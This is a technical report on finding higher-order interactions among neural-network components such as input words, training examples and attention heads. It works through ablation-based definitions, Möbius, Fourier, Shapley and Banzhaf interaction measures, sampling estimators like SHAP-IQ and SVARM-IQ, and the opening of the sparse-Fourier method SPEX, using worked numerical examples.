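# Finding higher-order interactions among components of large neural networks

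## What an interaction is and how switching parts off measures it

A neural network's output depends jointly on the words of the prompt, the examples in its training data, and the internal units that process them. Attribution research traces an output back to these parts. Most attribution methods give each part a single score, which leaves out interactions. An interaction is the portion of a group's joint effect that the effects of its smaller subgroups do not explain. For example, two words can together carry a meaning that neither carries alone. Two internal units can also interact by doing the same job, so that removing one changes nothing as long as the other still works.

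### Components, ablation and the value function

Feature attribution studies a model's input, data attribution its training set, and component attribution its internals, and mostly separate communities have worked on each. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the three fields study different objects but hardly differ in technique, since all of them use perturbations, gradients or linear approximations. We can therefore use "component" for anything an experimenter can switch on or off, whether it is an input feature, a training example or a part of the network.

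Input features are the easiest to switch off. They may be words, sentences or patches of an image, and the experimenter replaces a word with a neutral placeholder or blurs a patch. Switching off a training example takes more work because it requires training a new copy of the model without that example. The part of the training data that a copy learns from is called a training subset. Attention heads are components of transformers, the layered networks behind today's language models. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each word, a head assigns weights to other words and uses them to combine information from those words. Researchers usually switch a head off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts.

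Switching components off is called ablation, or masking when the components are inputs. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that every ablation requires either running the model or retraining it. The computation this takes determines which interactions can feasibly be found.

The value function f(S) is a single number describing what the model does when only the components in the set S are left on. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses it for all three kinds of component. For a model that classifies film reviews, f(S) is the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score the model computes before converting scores to probabilities. For an image classifier trained on the subset S, it is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. For attention heads, it is the share of exam questions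 the model answers correctly with only the heads in S working.

In this report, S never stands for the components removed. Papers are inconsistent about this. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), for example, first uses S for the masked words and a few lines later for the words kept. Swapping "on" and "off" can reverse the sign of an interaction among an odd number of components, such as three.

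An interaction always depends on what "off" means. Setting a head to zero may push the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, while setting it to its average may not, and the two experiments can give different results about which heads matter. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) replaces what is switched off with values drawn from other inputs, and notes that the choice of those values defines the quantity it estimates.

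Whether components interact depends just as much on the scale of the output. Suppose a probability is 0.1 with two components off, 0.2 with either one on, and 0.4 with both on. On the probability scale, turning both on adds 0.1 more than the sum of the separate gains. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, because each component doubles the probability whether or not the other is on. A claim that two heads interact therefore needs to specify the output function f, including its scale.

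### Two words that reverse each other

The running example in *SPEX* is a line from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". We treat "never" and "fails" as the only two components and keep the other four words in place. The logits for positive sentiment, invented here to illustrate the arithmetic, are 0 with neither word, −1 with either word alone, and +2 with both.

If the two words acted independently, their joint effect would be −1 − 1 = −2. The actual effect is +2, and the difference of 4 is the interaction:

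f(both) − f("never" alone) − f("fails" alone) + f(neither) = 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4.

Marginal attribution methods give each component one score, so they have no separate score for the interaction of 4. The simplest of these methods, leave-one-out, removes one component from the complete input and records how much the output falls. It gives each word a score of 3, because removing either one lowers the logit from 2 to −1. The scores add up to 6, but removing both words lowers the logit by only 2. Zhang and colleagues list this failure to account for combinations as the long-standing weakness of leave-one-out, for both features and training data, and name the Shapley value as the remedy.

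The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a component's contribution over all the orders in which the components could be switched on. "Never" contributes −1 if it comes first and +3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is +1, and so is that of "fails". Each score combines the word's own effect of −1 with half of the interaction of 4, so the interaction can't be seen separately. Someone reading the two scores would conclude that each word makes the review warmer, although in this example either word by itself makes it colder. Kang and colleagues report the same pattern in a real sentiment model, where marginal methods gave positive credit to "never" and to "fails" and missed the double negative.

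### Synergy, redundancy and plain addition

The same four-term sum applies to any pair of components. Three small functions show what its sign means. The AND function outputs 1 only if both components are on, the OR function outputs 1 if at least one is, and the adder outputs how many are on.

| Components left on | "never", "fails" (invented) | AND | OR | Adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
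| First only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Interaction | +4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A positive interaction is a synergy, meaning that the components are worth more together than the sum of their separate worths. A negative interaction is a redundancy, meaning that they overlap and are worth less than that sum. Butler and colleagues expect redundancy between near-duplicates in training data, because a second copy of a picture teaches the model little new. They use "synergy" for cases where several examples together shape a decision boundary that none of them could shape alone. These signs apply when a higher f is better, and they reverse if f is a loss, where lower is better.

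AND and OR also respond differently to the usual experiment of changing one input at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a particular task, as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. It compares noising, which starts from a normal run and spoils one connection at a time, with denoising, which starts from a spoiled run and restores one connection at a time. Noising finds every input of an AND gate, since spoiling any of them brings the output down from 1 to 0. It can miss the inputs of an OR gate, because the output stays at 1 as long as one input is intact. Denoising finds every input of an OR gate but can miss those of an AND gate, because restoring one input leaves the output at 0 while the other is still spoiled. For a gate with two inputs, each experiment covers only three of the four input combinations,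 and measuring an interaction requires all four.

### Joint damage and separate damage

Work on attention heads usually reports damage, meaning how far the output falls when some heads are switched off, rather than f itself. This causes confusion about signs, most of which a short derivation resolves.

Let N be the set of all components, and let D(A) = f(N) − f(N without A) be the damage from ablating the group A while everything else stays on. For two components i and j, subtract the separate damages from the joint damage:

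D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j)

= [f(N) − f(N without i and j)] − [f(N) − f(N without i)] − [f(N) − f(N without j)]

= −[f(N) − f(N without i) − f(N without j) + f(N without i and j)].

The last bracket is the interaction of i and j with all other components on. The joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages therefore equals the negative of the interaction. In the review sentence, the joint damage is 2 and the separate damages are 3 each, so the difference is 2 − 6 = −4 and the interaction is +4.

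Backup parts follow the OR column. Removing either one does no damage and removing both does damage of 1, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages, although the interaction is −1. Parts in a chain, where each needs the other, follow the AND column. Removing either one or both does damage of 1, so the joint damage is less than the sum of 2. Under the definition in terms of f, a pair whose joint damage exceeds the sum is redundant, even though large joint damage can look like synergy. Other papers do not use these labels consistently. Kang and colleagues report a negative interaction among four words of a puzzle, and *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, by most of the same authors, calls it a synergy.

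GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, has a well-studied circuit with backup heads. The circuit completes sentences in which two people appear and the model must name the right one, and a few "name mover" heads do most of the final step. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that when researchers ablate these heads, a backup head engages and heads that had been working against the right answer lose some of their effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) set aside the three main name movers, ranked the other 141 heads in two ways, and measured how high eight documented backups ranked. It used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Ranking them by how much each head's effect grew once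 the three main name movers were ablated gave 0.94.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) provides evidence of the opposite kind. It ablated groups of heads involved in induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. In four models, the damage from removing the five strongest induction heads plus the damage from removing the rest of their group was well over the damage from removing the whole group. The paper describes this as heavy overlap between the parts. The damage overlaps because either removal takes away much of the same ability. The interaction in f is positive, as in a chain. A floor in the measurement can produce the same pattern without any chain, because once one ablation has destroyed an ability, another cannot destroy it again. The sums alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

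### From pairs to larger sets

For three components the recipe alternates signs over eight terms. Take the output with all three on, subtract the outputs for the three pairs, add those for the three single components, and subtract the output with none. What remains is the part of the triple's effect that no pair and no single component accounts for. For a set T of any size, with some further set R of other components left on, the general form is

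Δ_T f(R) = Σ over all subsets L of T of (−1)^(|T|−|L|) f(R ∪ L),

where |T| is the number of components in T, also called the order of the interaction. The formula leaves one thing open, the choice of R. The rest of the network might be off, on, or anything in between, and the interaction may differ each time. Most of the competing definitions in the literature are different answers to the question of what to do about R.

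The Möbius coefficient, which economists call the Harsanyi dividend, takes R to be empty, so it measures the interaction of T with everything else off. It is appealing because f(S) is exactly the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all the subsets of S. In the review sentence, the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −1 for each word and 4 for the pair, which sum to the logit of 2. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) builds on this idea by splitting a function into a constant, a pure main effect for each input, and a pure interaction for each larger set. Kang (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, describes the coefficients as unique importance scores for sets of inputs.

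The Fourier coefficient uses all the on/off combinations at once:

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ over all S of (−1)^|S∩T| f(S),

where n is the number of components. The factor (−1)^|S∩T| is a parity pattern. It is +1 when an even number of T's members are on and −1 when an odd number are. For a pair, F therefore compares the outputs when both components are in the same state with the outputs when they are in different states. In the example it is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. For "never" alone it is (0 + 1 − 1 − 2)/4 = −0.5, and the minus sign means that the word raises the logit on average. That reversal for single components is a nuisance of the convention, but the transform has a practical advantage. Kang and colleagues point out that small errors in f stay small in the Fourier coefficients, whereas the Möbius transform can amplify them.

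An interaction index averages Δ_T f(R) over the possible states R of the other components. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write this family of indices as weighted sums that differ only in their weights. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every R the same weight, 1/2^(n−|T|). The Shapley interaction index gives every size of R the same total weight and divides it equally among the sets of that size. The Möbius coefficient also belongs to this family and puts all its weight on the empty set. When T is a single component, the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices reduce to the ordinary Banzhaf and Shapley values.

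| Measure | "never" | "fails" | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Fourier coefficient | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| Shapley index | +1 | +1 | 4 |

With only two components, the Möbius coefficient, Banzhaf index and Shapley index agree because there are no other components to average over. With more components, they can differ. In an AND of four components, for example, the first two interact only when the other two are both on, with a strength of 1. Their Möbius coefficient is 0, because it is calculated with the other two off, when the output is always 0. Their Banzhaf index is 1/4, because the other two are both on in one of their four equally weighted states. Their Shapley index is 1/3, because it gives equal weight to having zero, one or two of the others on. Ablating the pair from the intact network would give 1. All four values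 are correct, so two studies that report different strengths for the same pair may not disagree about the model.

The Banzhaf index has a simple link to the Fourier coefficient. In the average over all states of the other components, every set S turns up exactly once, with the sign (−1)^(|T|−|S∩T|). That is T's parity pattern multiplied by (−1)^|T|. The average divides by 2^(n−|T|) where the Fourier formula divides by 2^n, which contributes a further factor of 2^|T|. Hence

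Banzhaf interaction of T = (−2)^|T| F(T).

For the pair this is 4 × 1 = 4, as in the table. Kang and colleagues derive the same formula through the Möbius coefficients. The conversion table in the appendix of *ProxySPEX* gives −2F(T) instead, which holds only for single components. Applied to the pair, it would give −2, turning a strong synergy into a redundancy, and it would reverse the sign for every other pair too. For triples the sign is right, but the size is four times too small.

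Aghilar and colleagues object to reading one signed number per pair as synergy or redundancy. Their test case is a function of three random bits that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If any bit is hidden by replacing it with a coin toss, the expected output is 1/2, whatever the other two are. It becomes 0 or 1 only when all three bits are known. Pair scores that follow the Möbius coefficients are therefore zero, and someone looking only at pairs would see no interaction. The Shapley interaction index spreads the triple's effect over the pairs and gives each of them 1/4 or −1/4, depending on the input, even though no pair has an effect by itself. They state that this is a failure on one minimal case, not an impossibility result for all functions.

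Searching for interactions among triples solves part of this problem, because the triple has a Möbius coefficient of 1/2 or −1/2 that the search can find. The rest remains, because a pair can be synergistic in some states of the other components and redundant in others, and an average may cancel the two. Aghilar and colleagues therefore record two numbers for each pair, the largest synergy and the largest redundancy found in any state. Each number describes an extreme case, which an experimenter who has tried only some of the states may have missed.

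### How many candidates there are, and how to check an answer

Under each of these definitions, measuring the interaction of one pair in one state takes only four runs of the model, but the large number of candidates makes the search difficult.

| Number of components | Pairs | Triples | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 8.25 trillion |

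A mid-sized language model has about 1,000 attention heads. Testing every pair among 1,000 components once, by ablation from the intact model, would take 500,501 runs: one with nothing removed, 1,000 with one component removed, and 499,500 with two. If the components are training examples, each run requires retraining the model. Exact Shapley or Banzhaf indices take even more runs because they need f for every combination. That is about a million runs for 20 components and more than 10^30 for 100, the number of words in a short review. For small n, sampling methods can estimate the indices from a fraction of the combinations.

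For larger n, the usual way out is to run the model on a limited number of random masks and fit a surrogate, a simpler function f̂ that predicts f(S) from S and from which the interactions can be read off. Someone then has to check that the surrogate resembles the model. The standard measure is faithfulness:

R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the mean of f. The formal definition sums over all 2^n masks. In practice researchers sum over random masks that the surrogate has not seen, 10,000 per input in Kang and colleagues' experiments and 1,000 in those of Butler and colleagues. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. Zero is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative value is worse than that.

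The review sentence gives an output of 0 with neither word, −1 with either one alone and 2 with both. These four outputs have a mean of 0, and their squared deviations add up to 6. The best surrogate without an interaction term predicts −1 with neither word, 0 with either one and 1 with both. Each prediction is off by 1, so the total squared error is 4 and R² is 1/3. Adding the pair term brings R² to 1. Using the two Shapley values as a surrogate, starting from the output with neither word, gives predictions of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The two middle predictions are off by 2 and the others are exact, so the total squared error is 8 and R² is −1/3. Shapley values are designed to add up to the output on the complete input, not to predict outputs on partial inputs. A poor R² for SHAP, the standard software method for estimating them, is therefore partly due to testing it on a task it was not designed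 for.

The R² of a surrogate without interaction terms also shows how much of a function's variance comes from interactions. Over all masks, the variance of f equals the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients, excluding the one for the empty set. In the example, the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. The pair accounts for two thirds of it, which is the share that the surrogate without an interaction term failed to predict. By the same rule, a high R² means that the surrogate's Fourier coefficients are accurate, as long as the test masks are uniformly random. Such masks switch off about half of the parts. With 100 words, they nearly always keep between 35 and 65, so a surrogate can score well on them and still poorly predict the effect of removing a single word from an intact review.

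## Measuring every interaction among about twenty components

With about twenty components, a researcher can score every pair and triple without first guessing which ones matter. The meaning of the scores depends on the index, and the estimator determines how many model runs are needed to compute them. Most research on indices and estimators extends the Shapley value from single components to sets.

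### Three indices that divide one output differently

The Shapley values of all the components add up to f(N) − f(∅), the output with every component on minus the output with every component off. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Once pairs and triples also receive scores, efficiency and the other rules that single out the Shapley value no longer determine a unique set of scores, so each index adds a rule of its own.

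The Shapley interaction index adds a recursive rule: a pair's score is the Shapley value of one member when the other is always on, minus its Shapley value when the other is always off. The index is generally not efficient, because its single scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to f(N) − f(∅) before the pair scores are included. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, recommend the k-Shapley values as a default, where k is the highest order scored. These keep the index's scores at order k and adjust the lower-order scores so that all the scores add up to f(N) − f(∅).

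*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) keeps efficiency and divides all effects of order k and above among the sets of size k. Each smaller set gets its Möbius coefficient, so its score includes nothing from larger sets. The index is named after the Taylor series in calculus, where the last term collects whatever the earlier terms leave over.

The Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression that predicts f(S) by adding up the scores of the components in S. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) adds a term for every set of up to k components and requires the prediction to be exact when all components are on and when all are off. A mask with s components on has a weight proportional to 1/C(n−2, s−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so errors count most on masks with nearly all components on or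 nearly all off. Weighting all masks equally instead gives the Faith-Banzhaf index, which has the highest possible R² on uniformly random masks for its order.

An AND of four components shows how far the indices can differ. The function has a single interaction, of order 4, so with k = 2 each index has to put that effect somewhere else. Their formulas give these scores:

| Index | Each component | Each pair | Total of all scores |
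|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| k-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

When three of the four components are on, the true output is 0, but the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 1/2 and the Faith-Shap scores to 3/10. Under Faith-Shap's own weights, the total squared error is 1.08 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.55 for Faith-Shap.

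The indices can even give the same interaction opposite signs. Tsai and colleagues consider eleven people whose joint payoff is 0 if fewer than two of them work. Otherwise it is 1 per person, minus a penalty p for each pair, since any two people may fail to cooperate. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the penalty. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1, because one person alone produces nothing, so each person's individual score is 0 and the full payoff of 5.5 is divided among the 55 pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0, because the synergy between the first two people to arrive cancels the penalty. With p = 0.2, the payoff of the full group is 0 and so is every Shapley-Taylor score, although six people would produce 3.

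Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for their own index, Shapley-Taylor, using a majority vote among three components, which outputs 1 if at least two are on. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0 and the triple −2. They find it strange that a function which depends on two components agreeing should show no pair interaction. However, the 0 is an average of two opposite effects, since two components are synergistic when the third is off and redundant when it is on. Faith-Shap's formula also gives each pair 0, because no pair term would improve its weighted prediction.

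Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two single-score methods is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. The same applies to these indices. Wanting to predict the effect of new masks is a reason to choose Faith-Shap, and wanting low-order scores free of high-order effects is a reason to choose Shapley-Taylor.

### Running every combination

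Exact enumeration runs the model on all 2^n masks and stores the outputs in a table. For twenty components, the million or so runs take about three hours at 100 runs per second, and each further component doubles the time. One pass over the table per component then converts the outputs into Möbius coefficients. Each pass subtracts every entry without the component from the matching entry with it. For twenty components this takes about 10.5 million subtractions, which require little compute. Each of the indices above is a weighted sum of these coefficients, so one table of outputs is enough to compute all of them, at any order.

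When runs are slow, researchers test only a sample of the possible subsets of components. The older approach, permutation sampling, draws a random ordering of the components and switches them on one by one. For the Shapley interaction index, each ordering provides information only about sets whose members are adjacent in it, which with 20 components means 19 of the 190 pairs.

### SHAP-IQ: using each run for every interaction

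Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearranged the definition of an index so that no run goes to waste. In symbols, with R for the other components left on, that definition is

I(T) = Σ over R of p(|R|) Δ_T f(R).

The weights p depend on the index. For the Shapley interaction index, p(r) = r!(n − |T| − r)!/(n − |T| + 1)!. Writing out Δ_T f(R) as its signed sum of outputs, each mask S appears exactly once, so

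I(T) = Σ over all S of w_T(S) [f(S) − f(∅)],

where w_T(S) = (−1)^(|T|−|S∩T|) p(|S| − |S∩T|).

The output f(S) doesn't depend on T. Only the weight does, and computing it requires no run. If the experimenter draws M masks, each with a known probability q(S), the estimate is

Î(T) = (1/M) Σ over the sampled S of [f(S) − f(∅)] w_T(S)/q(S).

With 20 components, a single run therefore updates all 190 pair scores and all 1,140 triple scores. Dividing by q(S) corrects for how often each mask comes up, so the estimate is right on average. Its variance is the variance of one term of the sum, divided by M.

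That variance can be large because each term contains the whole output, including the part unrelated to T. For the Banzhaf index and uniformly random masks, w_T(S)/q(S) is +4 or −4 for a pair. If the output is about 10 above f(∅) on nearly every mask, each term is about +40 or −40. The terms mostly cancel, but after 10,000 runs the standard error is still 40/√10,000 = 0.4, which would hide an interaction of 0.1. For a triple, the factor is 8 and the standard error is 0.8. Measuring the pair with four runs that keep the other components in the same state would subtract the 10 exactly, but those runs would provide little information about other pairs. For Shapley interactions, Thies and colleagues proved in 2026 that the variance can also grow with the number of components.

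To limit the noise, SHAP-IQ runs all the masks of the smallest and largest sizes and samples only the sizes in between. The smallest and largest sizes have few masks, but those masks carry large weights in the Shapley-based indices. Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on film reviews of 14 words and images cut into 14 regions, using up to 16,384 runs, the total number of possible masks. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling for the Shapley interaction index and, on the reviews, for Shapley-Taylor. A direct regression did better for Faith-Shap on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ beat the regression on synthetic functions of 30 components.

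### SVARM-IQ: sorting runs into strata

*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) also reuses runs but combines their outputs differently. For each set T, it sorts the masks into strata by which members of T are on and how many other components are on. A pair among 20 components has 4 × 19 = 76 strata. Each run falls into one stratum for every pair, and the method updates that stratum's average output.

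The last step combines the averages. For the Shapley interaction index of a pair, the masks are grouped by how many other components are on. Each group's result is the average with both members of the pair on, plus the average with neither on, minus the two averages with only one on. The estimate is the mean of these results across all groups.

A large constant part of the output, such as the 10 in the example above, therefore no longer adds noise. Error now comes only from differences in output between masks in the same stratum, so if they all give the same output, a single run makes the stratum's average exact. Kolpaczki and colleagues show that the expected squared error for a pair is at most 2/B times the sum of the variances within the strata, where B is the number of runs left for sampling. So stratification helps most when masks of the same size produce similar outputs.

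They demonstrated the method on an image classifier, using a photograph of two Labradors cut into 16 patches. With 5,000 of the 65,536 possible runs, the scores for patches and pairs looked almost identical to the exact ones, while permutation sampling made visible errors. Patches showing different parts of a face, such as eyes and mouth, had positive interactions, while patches that both showed eyes had negative ones. This is only one photograph, but SVARM-IQ also did better than SHAP-IQ on average over 30 to 50 runs on reviews and images. SVARM-IQ's weakness is its memory use, because the number of strata grows exponentially with the order.

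### KernelSHAP-IQ: fitting one order at a time

Shapley values are the solution to a weighted regression over all masks, and KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, solves that regression on a sample of masks. Whether the Shapley interaction index is also the solution to a weighted regression was a long-standing open problem. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues proved that it is for pairs in *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024).

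The method first estimates the Shapley values and subtracts their predictions from the recorded outputs. It then fits the pair scores to the remainder, subtracts the pair predictions, and moves on to triples. The pair step works because Shapley values split each pair interaction equally between the two members. The two halves add up correctly when both members are on, but when only one is on, the prediction still includes its half, which the pair term must subtract. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each have a Shapley value of +1, and the pair has an interaction of 4. The prediction for "never" alone is therefore 1 − 4/2 = −1, which matches the actual output.

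For triples and larger sets, the method relies on a conjecture that Fumagalli and colleagues checked numerically but could not prove. Errors also carry over from each order to the next, because each order starts from the previous one's estimates.

In their tests, KernelSHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ on models of house prices and bicycle rentals, with 8 and 12 features. On 14-word reviews, it was about as accurate as SVARM-IQ for pairs and more accurate for triples. For one house-price prediction, longitude and latitude both had positive Shapley values, meaning that each raised the predicted price. When pair scores were included, latitude had almost no effect of its own, and most of its credit moved to its combination with longitude, which located the house in San Francisco.

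### The shapiq library and benchmark

These estimators were hard to compare because each paper tested them on its own small set of tasks. Muschalik and colleagues collected them in shapiq, an open-source Python library with seven algorithms for estimating interactions and seven more for Shapley values. When n is small, the library also computes exact values for 18 indices and related quantities.

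The accompanying benchmark covers 11 applications. In some, the components are input features, and f is a prediction, a loss or the uncertainty of a prediction. In others, the components are training examples, whole datasets or models in an ensemble, and f is the performance achieved with them. Combining the applications with different models and datasets gives 100 benchmark games in 2,042 configurations.

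For up to 16 components, the benchmark computes the ground truth by running every combination, at most 65,536. The library stores the results, which saves the most work when the components are training examples. Above 16 components, the benchmark uses only functions with a formula for the exact answer, such as decision trees and synthetic sums of AND functions, so it has no exact answers for neural networks with that many components.

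Regression estimators such as KernelSHAP-IQ were best at explaining individual predictions, while stratified estimators such as SVARM-IQ were best for training data and ensembles. Muschalik and colleagues explain that a model trained on more examples usually performs better, so grouping runs by the number of examples removes much of the variation. The training-data games also had more high-order interactions, which made the regressions less accurate. These rankings date from 2024, and Thies and colleagues have since achieved lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ with a 2026 method, ProxySHAP.

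### Why the methods stopped near twenty components

For n components, a regression with all interactions up to order 3 has n + C(n, 2) + C(n, 3) unknowns, one for each component, pair and triple.

| Components | Unknowns up to order 2 | Unknowns up to order 3 | Runs for exact enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 105 | 469 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 820 | 10,700 | about 1.1 trillion |
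| 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Ordinary least squares needs at least as many different runs as unknowns, because otherwise many sets of scores fit the outputs equally well. With 20 components, 1,350 runs are about 0.13 per cent of all combinations. With 100 components, explaining one short review would take at least 166,750 runs and require a matrix with about 28 billion entries. Fitting one order at a time barely helps, since the triples alone account for 161,700 unknowns.

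SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ avoid solving these equations, but they still keep an estimate for every candidate interaction. For triples among 100 components, SVARM-IQ would keep about 127 million averages. SHAP-IQ can also score a chosen few interactions, but this helps only if the user already knows which ones to check.

The answers were also hard to check, because beyond about twenty components nobody could test every combination of components in a real network to obtain the ground truth. The tests of SHAP-IQ at 30 components and KernelSHAP-IQ at 40 used synthetic functions whose interactions were already known.

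A regression that favours solutions with few nonzero scores can work with fewer runs than unknowns, but it still has to list every candidate interaction. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX, the first practical method that avoids listing them all, to search for the large interactions directly.

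## SPEX: finding interactions among up to a thousand input features

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) searches for the large Fourier coefficients of a value function. Kang and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It combines masks from signal processing with error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message after noise has garbled part of it.

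### The assumption that few interactions are large

A review of 1,000 words has 2^1,000 Fourier coefficients, and no method could recover an arbitrary function with that many coefficients from a few tens of thousands of runs. SPEX therefore depends on two assumptions about real models: only a few coefficients are large (sparsity), and those coefficients belong to small sets, in practice of up to five components (low degree).

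Researchers can check both assumptions directly when the input has few enough features to run the model on every combination of them. Kang did this with about 20 input features for a decision-tree model that diagnoses breast cancer and for two versions of BERT, an early language model. One version classified sentiment and the other answered multiple-choice questions. For all three models, a few thousand of the roughly one million Möbius coefficients were enough to bring R² close to 1, and nearly all the important coefficients were of low order.

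Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tested three larger language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words from each as components, which gives 1,024 possible interactions per sentence. They counted an interaction as salient if its Möbius coefficient exceeded 5 per cent of the largest one for that sentence. The average number of salient interactions per sentence was about 29 for OPT-1.3B, 51 for LLaMA-7B and 30 for Aquila-7B. The number varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B.

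They also proved that sparsity follows from three conditions on the model:

- There are no interactions above some order M, where M is smaller than the number of components n.
- The average output, taken over all masks of the same size, never falls as more components are left on.
- The average output doesn't collapse under masking. With m′ components on, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m components on, for some constant p.

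Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions of order k is at most on the order of n^(p+δ)/(τ|η|), where τ is the threshold for counting as salient, δ is a correction term, and η is the share of the order-k effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. The bound is therefore weak when these effects nearly cancel. In the three language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5. With p = 1.5, switching off half the words leaves at least 35 per cent of the average output.

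The second condition held for 85 to 90 per cent of the sentences. The other sentences had somewhat more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but were still sparse. The first condition is very weak in this test, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9, which excludes only the single interaction among all ten words. The bound was between 184 and 293 interactions, several times the actual number. The proof therefore makes sparsity plausible for well-trained models, but the supporting measurements cover only ten words, while SPEX relies on the same property for up to a thousand.

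Some functions are not sparse. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises the sky if at least one of many patches is blue, which is a large OR. An OR of ten components has 1,023 Möbius coefficients of size 1. Its Fourier transform is not sparse either, with 1,023 coefficients of size 1/1,024 in addition to the constant. A search for large Fourier coefficients would miss all 1,023, so SPEX can overlook a large group of components when any one of them is enough to produce the output.

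Sparsity also depends on the transform. An AND of three components has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but eight nonzero Fourier coefficients. A sum of 30 such ANDs has at most 240 nonzero Fourier coefficients, which is still few. Evidence of sparsity in Möbius coefficients therefore also applies to SPEX, as long as each interaction involves few components.

### Why the earlier Möbius algorithm failed under noise

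A predecessor of SPEX searched for Möbius coefficients. Kang based it partly on group testing, which Robert Dorfman first described in 1943 as a way to reduce the number of syphilis tests needed for soldiers by pooling their blood samples. If a function of n inputs has K nonzero coefficients of order t or less, the algorithm needs on the order of K·t·log n runs. On synthetic functions of 1,000 inputs with 100 nonzero coefficients, it recovered every coefficient exactly.

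Kang and colleagues report that the algorithm fails on real models because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. Much of this noise comes from the many small interactions that the search ignores, each of which shifts the outputs slightly. A Möbius coefficient of order k is a sum of 2^k outputs with alternating signs, so if each output has independent noise with variance σ², the coefficient has noise with variance 2^k σ². A Fourier coefficient is an average, so its noise falls as more outputs are used.

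For example, suppose an experimenter transforms the outputs of 256 masks, and the noise in each output has a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise in a Möbius coefficient can reach a standard deviation of 16 × 0.5 = 8. In a Fourier coefficient, it is 0.5/16, or about 0.03. The pair "never" and "fails" from the film review has a Möbius coefficient of 4 and a Fourier coefficient of 1, so the noise could hide the pair in the Möbius transform but not in the Fourier transform.

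Kang proved that a version of the Möbius algorithm withstands noise. But the proof assumes noise of the same variance in every coefficient computed from the masks, whereas noise in the model's outputs causes larger errors in higher-order coefficients.

Sparse Fourier transforms for on/off functions already existed, and noise had been the main obstacle for them too. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) describes its algorithm as "absolutely not robust to noise", and even rounding errors caused trouble on very large signals. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) made the transform robust while increasing the number of samples by only a constant factor. *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues, 2019) then used the low-degree assumption to reduce the number of samples to the order of k·d·log n, for k coefficients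 of order up to d. SPEX builds on *SPRIGHT*, but when Kang and colleagues applied *SPRIGHT* unchanged, it failed on every problem in the SPEX paper.

### Masks that add coefficients together in bins

SPEX gives each component a random label of b binary digits and each mask a b-digit binary number. A component is on in a mask if its label and the mask's number share a 1 in an odd number of positions. With b = 8, this gives 256 masks, regardless of the number of components.

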